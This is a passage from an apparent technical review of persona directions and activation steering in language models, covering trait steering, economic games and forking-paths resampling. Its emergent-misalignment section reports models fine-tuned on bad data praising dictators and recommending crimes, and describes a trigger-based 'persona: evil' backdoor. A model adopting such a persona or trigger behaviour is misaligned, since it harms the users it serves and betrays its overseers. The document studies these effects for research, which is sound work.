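The Assistant Axis groups together all characters other than the Assistant. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) instead built a separate direction for each of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinical conduct, primary teaching, work as an autonomous agent, and general style and personality. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed a trait. Zeng and colleagues then compared the average score without steering with the gain in score at the strongest steering they tried.

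| Class | Score without steering | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable direction | 1 | 6 |

All nine traits of an autonomous agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The largest gains came from exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results listed which of the 17 clinical traits were desirable, and the list matched the traits natural in both models, with one exception.

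The classes are less distinct than their names suggest. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain only 5 points, so a natural trait may gain little only because the scale ends at 100. The definitions also don't cover a trait that starts above 70 and gains more than 10 points. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b did this, rising from 76.0 to 86.3, and Zeng and colleagues counted it as steerable. They didn't steer with random directions of the same length, so they can't tell how much any vector of that length would have raised the scores. The responses were all scored by gpt-oss-20b, including its own.

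An average score can hide a split between high and low scores. In one experiment, the researchers couldn't build an "evil" direction for gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil examples, so they took the direction from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing a task above honesty and consent. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. For scores between 0 and 100 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is √(61.6 × 38.4), or 48.6, which requires every score to be 0 or 100. Since 44.4 is close to that maximum, the steered model must mostly have written answers that were either very evil or hardly evil at all.

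Zeng and colleagues found that the remaining refusals began in the chain of thought, where the model identified that its reasoning was heading towards harmful content and changed course. Sampling could therefore split the responses to a single prompt, with some runs happening to raise the objection and others not. However, the standard deviation pools answers to different questions, so it could also come from the model always refusing some questions and never refusing others, with no split on any one prompt.

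Trait directions do not always combine well, which bears on whether a set of them adds up to a persona. Zeng and colleagues added the directions for two traits in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits were about as strong as they were alone. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar limit with whole characters. Steering scored slightly higher than a prompt at giving a model a personality trait (90.8 against 87.9), but much lower at making it imitate a public figure (51.4 against 89.1). A direction may therefore be able to make a speaker more sarcastic but not replace it with a different speaker.

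### Games about money and trust

Sun and Zhang used six games from economics to test whether the altruism direction they built for Qwen 2.5-7B also affects decisions. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering at β = 3.

When the researchers asked the model to be altruistic, its responses had higher projections onto the direction, and another model rated them as more altruistic. Asking it to be selfish changed neither measure much compared with making no request. The researchers suggest that either the model is already selfish by default or selfishness doesn't lie on the same line as altruism.

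Sun and Zhang compute these projections from hidden states averaged over every token of a response, including the tokens that state the amount and the ones that justify it. A response that gives away $50 and praises kindness would project strongly on altruism even if nothing before the response had indicated what the model would do. To predict individual decisions, they would have to take the projection from the tokens before the amount and compare repeated samples of one game.

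Negative steering had inconsistent effects. The model became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but below −2 it offered more money in the dictator game and in the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If β moved the model along a scale from a selfish persona to a generous one, its offers should have kept falling as β decreased.

The model's reasoning changed along with its decisions. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at β = −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at β = 3. "Kind" appeared 1.1 times at β = 3 and almost never otherwise. This is some evidence that the model's character changed, since a generous character should also talk about generosity.

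Sun and Zhang built a second direction, for forgiveness, from responses that favoured second chances, and tested it in games where the other player had often behaved badly. In a trust game, the model chose how much of $100 to send to a player who had earlier kept everything. The amount sent would triple, and the other player could return some of it. As steering towards forgiveness increased, a second model rated the responses as more forgiving, but the amounts sent fell. The steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it sympathised with the other player's difficulties and pointed to the possible gains.

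A cautious person who believes in second chances might send $30, so the steered responses aren't necessarily incoherent. But the same direction also made choices less forgiving in two other games, one about paying to punish someone and one about choosing a partner. A researcher who measured only how the model talked would have concluded that its choices had become more forgiving. Attributing a choice to a persona therefore requires measuring the choice itself as well as the character of the surrounding text.

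### Big Five directions

The Big Five is a standard description of human personality in terms of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for these traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and had the model fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each one and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave each character a score for each trait, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

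The researchers then put these descriptions in prompts, asked the model ten unrelated questions, and recorded its hidden states. They averaged the states of all characters with the same score s on a trait, and fitted

s = w·a + b,

where a is the averaged state and the weights w are the trait's direction. They did this separately for the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go with its opposite, although no such list of adjectives had been part of the training.

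To steer the model, they added a multiple of a direction at the final token of the prompt, in every layer. The model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Five of these were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and five introverted, such as "I have little to say". The results depended on where the direction came from:

| Source of the direction | Effect on the statements chosen |
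|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | Steady change from introverted to extraverted, in steps |
| Average over the answer | More gradual change, but less reliable |
| Last token of the prompt | No reliable change |

The direction from the last token of the prompt matters most for predicting a choice before the model answers. This direction could tell a sociable adjective from a shy one, but steering with it couldn't make the model choose sociable statements. A persona direction that predicted choices from that position might likewise have little influence on them.

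The steps are expected because the model can only pick a whole number of extraverted statements. Individual replies could still help show whether the model mixes personas. If it mixed a strongly extraverted persona with a strongly introverted one, each reply should contain either five extraverted statements or five introverted ones, and steering should change how often each type of reply appears. A single, moderately extraverted persona should often choose some of each. Both cases can produce the same plot of the average share of extraverted statements, so the test requires individual replies from repeated samples.

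This type of steering had little or no visible effect in two other cases. When the prompt contained a description of an extravert, steering had no visible effect at any strength. By contrast, steering with Gilg and colleagues' preference direction still changed choices under persona prompts. Steering also barely changed the model's answers to open-ended questions, such as how it would deal with an unhappy customer. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the answers, and they note that a real difference in personality might be hard to see in them.

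Steering one trait may also affect others. Frising and Balcells found that the five directions were nearly independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites later work by Bhandari and colleagues in which Big Five directions depended on one another. If extraversion and agreeableness overlap in a model, a change in its choices after steering towards extraversion could come from either trait.

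### What a mixture and a graded preference predict

These experiments show that steering along some persona directions can change choices. Researchers could also use steering to help distinguish a persona mixture from a graded preference, by measuring how the share of A choices changes with steering strength.

Suppose the 70/30 split between the geometry proof and the mattress advertisement comes from two personas. Persona 1 picks the proof, A, with a probability of 0.9, and persona 2 picks it with a probability of 0.2. If w is the weight of persona 1, then

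p(A) = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

The observed share of 0.70 requires a weight of 5/7, or about 0.71. If steering changes only this weight, w, then p(A) must stay between 0.2 and 0.9 however strong the steering is, because w can't go below 0 or above 1.

If a single persona has a graded preference, steering might instead change the difference between its utilities for the two tasks. Then

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.85 + s))),

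where s is the change in that difference. With a large enough push, p(A) can come as close to 0 or 1 as the researcher likes. The table compares the two accounts, assuming that the same push s adds to the log-odds of persona 1 (the logarithm of w / (1 − w)) in the mixture and to the utility difference in the single persona.

| Push s | p(A) if steering changes the mixture's weights | p(A) if steering changes one persona's utilities |
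|---|---|---|
| −4 | 23% | 4% |
| −2 | 38% | 24% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% |
| 4 | 89% | 99% |

A mixture also constrains how the shares for different pairs of tasks change together. Suppose that on a second pair, persona 1 picks A with a probability of 0.6 and persona 2 with a probability of 0.4. The share of A on that pair is 0.4 + 0.2w, with the same w. Whenever steering moves the first share by 7 percentage points, it has to move the second by 2. On a third pair, where both personas pick A with a probability of 0.7, steering can't change the share.

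This constraint does not apply to a single persona. If the same push of 2 applied to the utilities on both questions, the first share would rise by about 25 points and the second, which starts at 54 per cent, by about 36. Under the mixture, the same push would raise the first by about 16 points and the second by about 5. A direction could also raise only the value of teaching tasks, and the shares would then move independently.

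The predictions weaken if we relax their assumptions. If persona 1 always picks A and persona 2 never does, changing the weights can also take p(A) from 0 to 1. Even if both are undecided, the mixture may include a very rare persona who always picks B, and strong enough steering could make that persona common and bring p(A) close to 0. A pre-trained model can imitate a huge range of characters, so p(A) near zero would rule out only a mixture of a few undecided personas. The questions themselves may also change the weights, since a prompt about geometry suggests a different speaker from a prompt about mattresses, and the shares would then not follow a single w. Steering could also change the weights and the personas' preferences at the same time.

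If p(A) levelled off at 0.9, that would be more informative, unless damage to the model caused it. Strong steering can make a model's answers close to random, which pulls p(A) towards 0.5 when there are two options. The researcher would therefore need to find the limits of p(A) at steering strengths where the model still answers unrelated questions normally. She could then give the model a backstory for each supposed persona and check whether each persona, on its own, picks A at the rate where the curve levelled off.

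### The closest test so far

None of the steering studies described so far compares these two predictions. Gilg and colleagues moved the choice rate from about 1 to 99 per cent by steering along a preference direction. That range is too wide for personas with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, but it would fit personas with firm and opposite preferences.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, because they explain steering as a change in the weights of hidden personas. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say statements associated with a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from its logits. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree would cancel out. They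 varied the steering strength (m) and the number of earlier answers in the prompt that fitted the persona (N, from 0 to 128).

In their model, earlier answers act as evidence for the persona, and steering changes its prior probability, the weight it has before any evidence. If p is the probability of the persona, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where they fit a, b, γ and α to the data. The exponent makes each further answer count for less than the one before. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The model also predicted how many earlier answers it would take for the persona to become more likely than not at a given strength.

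This accuracy doesn't favour a mixture over a graded preference. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the persona always gives its own answer and that without it the model always gives the other one. The probability of the answer therefore equals the probability of the persona and can range from 0 to 1. Replacing the log-odds of the persona with a single persona's utility difference between "Yes" and "No" gives the same equation with the same four numbers, so both accounts predict the observed S-shaped curve.

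If the personas are themselves uncertain, the equation would need two more numbers, for the lowest and highest share of the persona's answer that changing the weights can produce. Bigelow and colleagues could fit these to the same measurements and see whether the predictions improved. They would have to fit individual statements, because an average of 0.5 could come from statements that each have a probability of 0.5 or from equal numbers of statements at 0 and 1. Their published fits use averages over many statements, and they report that their model fits these averages better than it fits the raw data.

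They also found that beyond a certain steering strength, which differed between personas, the probability of the persona's answer stopped rising and moved back towards 0.5, even after many earlier answers in the persona's voice. In the cases that behaved normally, the share came close to its maximum before this happened, so there may be a usable range of strengths in which to look for limits such as 0.2 and 0.9.

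### Why a successful push does not explain the unsteered split

If steering towards the teacher raises the share of A from 70 to 90 per cent, that does not show that differences along that direction determined which of the original 100 runs ended in A. When the answer is a single letter, the original runs all share one hidden state, so there are no such differences. The steered runs all share another, so sampling still determines which of them end in A.

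If the model writes a paragraph before choosing, its hidden states can differ between runs along the persona direction, but steering may shift them much further than they differ naturally. The choice may also depend on something other than this direction. Gilg and colleagues could reverse the model's usual choices by adding their preference direction, but removing it left nearly all of those choices unchanged.

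There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many different vectors can have the same effect. For small pushes, steering changes the logits by approximately βJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each logit is to each number in the hidden state. If some vector u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then

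J(v + u) = Jv,

and v + u steers the model just as v does. They argue that large models have many such vectors.

The two directions can still rank the same runs in opposite orders. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the logits depend only on the first. Adding v = (2, 0) or v′ = (2, 3) then has the same effect on the logits. But if two runs have the states (3, 0) and (1, 5), they project to 6 and 2 on v, so the first run looks more like a teacher. On v′ they project to 6 and 17, so the second run does. A researcher can't tell from successful steering alone which ranking to trust.

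Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and measured how much the outputs' trait scores changed. The changes were mostly below 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a negligible effect. They then built a second vector for each trait by principal component analysis. The two vectors for a trait often pointed in different directions, and for sentiment in Llama they were partly opposed (cosine similarity −0.54). The outputs they produced still differed little.

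The mathematical point is stronger than these experiments, which compare one steered output with another. Two vectors that both had almost no effect would also pass the tests. Studies that steer with random directions usually find much weaker effects than with the intended direction, so not every vector works equally well. The experiments better support the claim that part of a steering vector can be irrelevant to its effect, which is enough to make projections onto the vector unreliable.

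To find out whether a persona direction explains an existing split, the researcher would need to remove the natural differences along it instead of adding a large push. She could sample 100 opening paragraphs from the prompt about geometry and mattresses, and estimate p(A) after each by continuing it many times. She would then repeat the continuations while holding the projection on the teacher direction at the average of the 100 runs:

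h ← h − v(h·v − m),

where v again has a length of 1 and m is that average. Activation capping uses nearly the same operation, except that it changes only the states below a threshold. She would have to apply it at every position, because the network could otherwise recover the difference from the opening paragraph. If p(A) had ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 across the paragraphs and now stayed near 0.7, the direction would have carried most of what made the runs differ. If random directions of the same length had no such effect, she could rule out general damage from the intervention as the reason.

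## Models fine-tuned on narrow bad data: persona directions and mixed answers

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, can change a model's apparent character much as steering can. It can also leave the model giving mixed answers without any intervention in its hidden states. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

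The effect was partial. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20 per cent of Betley and colleagues' samples were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions.

The broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. Training on secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So what the examples imply about their author seems to matter, and several research groups suspect that the fine-tuned model has taken on the persona of someone who would hand over insecure code without a warning.

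A rate of 20 per cent over eight questions could in principle come almost entirely from one or two questions that the model always answers badly. But fine-tuned models do give mixed answers to single questions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, collected 69 questions to which one model, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, had given both a misaligned and an aligned answer. In Nadaf's main experiment, the share of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others, and was above zero on 58 of 83. No share reached one half, so each of these 58 questions got some misaligned answers and some that were not. (The answers come from three seeds, which may be separate training runs, so part of this variation could lie between models.)

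### A feature for a toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't specific to code.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

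h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The dictionary had 2.1 million directions, of which only 64 had a non-zero weight at any one token. The network learns these directions without labels, and researchers then interpret each one by reading the texts in which its weight is highest. A persona vector, by contrast, starts from a trait that the researcher has named.

Wang and colleagues computed the average weight of every direction over 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 directions whose weights had increased most, steered GPT-4o along each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest direction, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had its highest weights on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its weight was also high on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules, and it separated these from harmless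 prompts with an AUC of 0.96. Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

A single villain persona doesn't fully describe the changes. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical answers than models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice, and their feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

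The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this group, and its average activation on a single question was enough to classify a model accurately. Wang and colleagues calculated these averages by pooling all the tokens of a conversation except the system message (the developer's opening instructions). They used the feature to tell models apart, and didn't compare the misaligned and aligned answers that one model gives to the same question. Their misalignment score also differs somewhat from the share of misaligned responses a model would naturally give, because they drew a new response whenever the model refused, went off topic, or gave an incoherent or absurd answer.

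When only 5 per cent of the mixed training data was bad, the feature became more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The earlier rise in average activation could mean that the model had become slightly more likely to adopt a toxic persona, but not enough for it to appear in the samples, or that a single persona had become slightly worse.

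The same team also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for bad answers. Before this training, its chains of thought often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, some referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT". These remarks are the most direct sign in this work that a particular run has taken on a different character. It would be evidence for a persona mixture if, on a single question, runs with such a remark ended in misaligned answers more often than runs without one. Wang and colleagues report how often the remarks occur but not this comparison. Anyone could use the remarks to predict misaligned answers by reading the chain of thought, without using hidden states.

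### Training a character directly

If the bad examples work by suggesting a character, examples that express the character openly should have a stronger effect. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars as an evil assistant, then fine-tuned the models on its answers. The models became clearly misaligned, while their scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. Fine-tuning the same two models on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment.

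Another experiment used 1,000 training examples to build a "persona switch". Half of the examples began with a trigger, such as the words "persona: evil", and had malicious answers. The other half contained the same questions without the trigger and had helpful answers. The fine-tuned models expressed the evil trait strongly when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal without it.

To connect this behaviour with hidden states, Su and colleagues built an evil direction using the method that Sun and Zhang used for altruism, then projected the average hidden state of each response onto it. The projections were high with the trigger and low without it. They were also high for prompts that drew out harmful instructions and low for direct requests that failed to do so.

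These comparisons are all between different prompts, so the prompt could cause both the projection and the answer. The projections also average over the whole response, so they could reflect the answer itself. Both problems also apply to the Assistant Axis. Su and colleagues didn't change the hidden states to test whether behaviour would change as a result, and they describe this evidence as correlational.

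Their training set could still be adapted to test persona probes. Without the triggers, it would pair every question with one malicious and one helpful answer, and a model trained on it should give mixed answers to a single question. The researcher would know that the examples came from two characters, whereas nobody knows whether that is true of an ordinary model's 70/30 split. If a method for detecting personas failed on this model, its failure to find them on the geometry and mattress prompt would be only weak evidence that there were none.

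### The same words from two speakers

Persona vectors usually come from responses that differ in wording as well as in character. Nadaf avoided this by using identical text. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote a response under a neutral prompt and then processed the same response twice more, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. With n tokens in the response, the difference is

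d = (1/n) Σ_t [h_t(reckless) − h_t(cautious)].

The words are the same at every position t and only the description of the speaker differs, so neither the advice nor its tone can contribute to d. But each position can take in information from the prompt, so d may partly reflect the word "reckless" or the instruction to be reckless. Gilg and colleagues' persona prompts raised the same problem.

Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including code and sports. In each domain, the four directions that best summarised the differences define a *subspace*. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The part common to all four domains overlapped by only 0.182 with a subspace built the same way from differences in style. The model thus appears to represent reckless speakers similarly whether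 they discuss code or sports. Nadaf took these measurements before any fine-tuning, so the subspaces cannot be a by-product of misaligned training.

### Removing and adding the subspace

To test whether emergent misalignment depends on this subspace, Nadaf removed it from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on narrow bad advice:

h ← h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The removal applied on every pass through the network, so training could not make use of these directions.

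A judge model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning with the subspace removed led to none. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

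In the reverse test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad data. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any of these strengths.

These are the best-controlled interventions in this group of studies, but they come from one author and one model. The removal also had a serious side effect, lowering a measure of how well the model had learned the narrow bad behaviour from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may have failed to become broadly misaligned because it never learned the bad advice, or because it lost the ability to represent a bad character, or perhaps any character. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.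 The random subspace was also a limited control, since it may have carried much less of the information in the hidden states.

This model's answers didn't show the contrast that first suggested a persona, in which insecure code causes more misalignment than an educational version of it. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational code. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, where insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers.

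Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model is more relevant to an existing split. When Nadaf did this while the model generated its answers, misalignment fell by 36 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 52), and removing a random subspace made almost no difference. The operation sets the component in the subspace to zero instead of holding it at the average of the runs, so the reduction could come from changing the level that all the runs share as well as from removing the differences between them.

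A model can be partly misaligned without having a general bad persona. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its context, such as keeping research data so that others can check the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent, depending on the model.

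Bakman and colleagues built a direction for misalignment in each of three areas and found them nearly perpendicular. For emergent misalignment, they cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which directions from different training sets had cosine similarities above 0.8. So a habit carried over from one context to another can also make a model misbehave only some of the time.

### Two characters or one?

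Suppose a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. Fine-tuning may have added a villain with a weight of 0.2 alongside the old assistant, or it may have changed the assistant into one character who misbehaves with a probability of 0.2. The overall rate is the same either way, as with the 70/30 split between the two tasks. Nadaf's increase from 0 to 45.4 per cent and the fall from 27.7 per cent to zero could each be a change in a villain's weight or in one character's behaviour.

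If a villain who always misbehaves had the same weight on every question, and the assistant never misbehaved, every question would have the same rate of misbehavior. Nadaf's rates ranged from zero to nearly half, which rules out only this simplest mixture. The villain might still have a weight of about 0.5 throughout and misbehave on only some questions, or some questions might evoke the villain more strongly than others. A single character could also be more tempted by some questions.

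The judge's scores are more informative. Nadaf's fine-tuned model had an average alignment score of 34.0, and the model trained without the subspace scored 59.4 points higher, or about 93. If 27.7 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers came from a villain and the rest from an ordinary assistant scoring 93, the average would have been at least 67. For it to be 34, the other 72.3 per cent of answers can't have averaged more than 47. Some of them may have been malicious answers that Nadaf excluded as incoherent, but average coherence was 85.9, so there were too few of these to bring the average down to 34.

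Many of the answers that didn't count as misaligned must still have been poor, so this model was not simply switching between a villain and its original, well-behaved persona. The answers could come from a mixture of a villain and a careless adviser, or from a single bad character whose answers fall on both sides of the threshold. Nadaf notes that the judge used only about ten scores, so the reported rate depends heavily on how often it gave one particular score. A histogram of the scores for repeated answers to one question would show whether they form separate groups, although the judge's rounding could also create gaps.

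Longer answers offer another way to test whether a model switches between two characters or plays a single one that sometimes gives bad answers. Wang and colleagues asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, and a model fine-tuned on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Suppose that 20 per cent of the ideas across many such lists are criminal. If the model wrote each list either as a villain who suggests only crimes or as an assistant who suggests none, 20 per cent of the lists would contain ten criminal ideas and the rest would contain none. If it wrote every list as one character with a 20 per cent chance of suggesting a crime each time, only 11 per cent of the lists would contain no criminal ideas, and 77 per cent would contain between one and three.

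However, the model generates each idea with the earlier ones in its context, just as it would when answering a second question in the same sample. One criminal idea near the top could therefore lead to a whole list of them, even if the model had no villain persona at the start.

### Comparing answers to the same question

To find out whether a model's hidden states distinguish its misaligned answers to a question from its other answers, researchers would have to compare answers the model gave to the same prompt. The table shows what each study compared when it built or applied its persona directions, and which hidden states it used.

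| Study | What it compares | Hidden states used | Both kinds of answer to the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A model before and after fine-tuning | Average over all tokens except the system message | No |
| Su and colleagues | Different prompts, triggers and training sets | Average over the response | No |
| Nadaf | One response after two descriptions of the speaker | Average over the response | No |
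| Bakman and colleagues | Misaligned and aligned responses, across questions | Average over the response | No |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Misaligned and aligned answers to each of 50 questions | Average over the answer | Yes |

The closest study is by Haseeb and Tahir, who fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They used 50 of their 69 questions to build a misalignment direction for each model. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state over the aligned answer from the average over the misaligned answer, then averaged the differences across questions. Since both answers follow the same prompt, the subject of the question cancels out.

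Differences in the answers' wording remain in the direction. If one answer recommends robbing a bank and the other recommends freelance work, the direction may reflect the difference between crime and work as well as any difference in character. Haseeb and Tahir warn that it may encode content or style. Their medical model wrote all the answers, including those they used to build directions for the other two models.

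They read a hidden state before the answer, at the last token of the prompt, but only to compare the fine-tuned models with the original. In each of the three models, fine-tuning had moved this state towards the misaligned direction on all ten questions in a separate set. This shift may help explain why a fine-tuned model misbehaves more often. It can't explain which samples misbehave, because every sample from a given prompt shares the same state.

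They then traced the shift to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. During generation, they replaced the output of five heads in each fine-tuned model with the output of the same heads in the original. Over nine questions with 16 answers each, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to misalignment, but the lower rate again fits either a mixture of personas in which the villain has less weight or a single character who behaves better.

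None of these studies predicts which sampled answers to a question will be misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir's pairs could be a starting point because they contain both outcomes for each question. A researcher would need many more samples per question, including answers that fell between the two categories. She would also have to read the hidden states before the misaligned content appears and check whether the words written up to that point predict the outcome equally well.

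## Repeated samples from one prompt: when the outcome becomes readable

Repeated runs of one prompt start from the same hidden states and diverge only when the sampler draws different tokens, such as "Sure" and "Well" in the earlier example. A probe can therefore start to predict a run's outcome only at some point in the sampled text. Researchers can look for that point by going back to each token of a finished answer and resampling everything after it.

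### Resampling from every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced this method as *forking paths analysis*. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer by always taking the most probable next token. At each position t, they listed up to ten tokens w that had a probability of at least 5 per cent, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model extracted the final answer from every continuation. The distribution of final answers at position t is then

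o_t = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · o_{t,w},

where o_{t,w} is the distribution over continuations that begin with w. If the possible answers are A and B, o_t gives the chance of each, given the text so far.

To detect abrupt changes, the researchers measured how far o_t had moved from its starting distribution and fitted a series of straight lines to that distance, with breaks between them. The analysis took about a million tokens per answer, so they used only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. When GPT-3.5 was asked to join the last letters of four names, they found at least one break, with 90 per cent confidence, in 63 per cent of answers. The figure was 43 per cent for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, between 27 and 32 per cent for mathematical word problems and multi-step factual questions, 7 per cent for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips.

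GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens of its answer, the most common final answer across samples was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At token 34, the answer named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and the distribution of final answers then concentrated on her. Continuations that began with "Robin" at this position led to completely different final answers from those that began with "Mia".

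Taking the most probable token at every step had therefore led GPT-3.5 to an answer that was not the most common among its samples. A single run at temperature zero can misrepresent how a model's answers are split. Some other forks were at tokens that look trivial. In a word problem about electricity, GPT-3.5's most likely answer was $3,528 if it wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote a different token.

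Bigelow and colleagues note that a person who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might. But these forks aren't evidence of a change of persona, because the same helpful assistant could name either actress. The researchers also had no access to GPT-3.5's hidden states, so they couldn't check whether a fork could be predicted from them.

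If the true share of an outcome is 50 per cent, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent jumps may be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two open models with 8 billion parameters, using 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 continuations per branch, as well as 1,000 continuations for two questions. The curves became smooth except at a few positions, where the distribution still changed sharply. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as it should if it comes only from sampling. Most tokens therefore hardly affect the outcome, but a few affect it a great deal, at least for short answers to this kind of question.

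### What a changing share says about a single run

Write p_t for the chance that a run will end in A, given its first t tokens. Over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities, the average of p_{t+1} equals p_t. Individual runs move up or down, and by the end each has reached 0 or 1. The variance of the outcome is the sum of all these movements:

p_0(1 − p_0) = Σ_t E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²].

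For the 70/30 split between the geometry proof and the mattress advertisement, the total variance is 0.21. Forking paths analysis shows where p_t moves within one run. To find out how predictable the outcome is across runs, the researcher would need to estimate p_t for many openings from the same prompt.

In the example with "Sure" and "Well", p_t was 0.86 after one word and 0.40 after the other. With these values, no probe or text reader at that position could exceed an AUC of 0.75, because the rest of the outcome depended on tokens that the sampler had not yet drawn.

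A probe can therefore predict the distribution of future outcomes very well and still be wrong about many individual runs. It can distinguish between runs only to the extent that their openings have already changed the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Reading the remaining possibilities from hidden states

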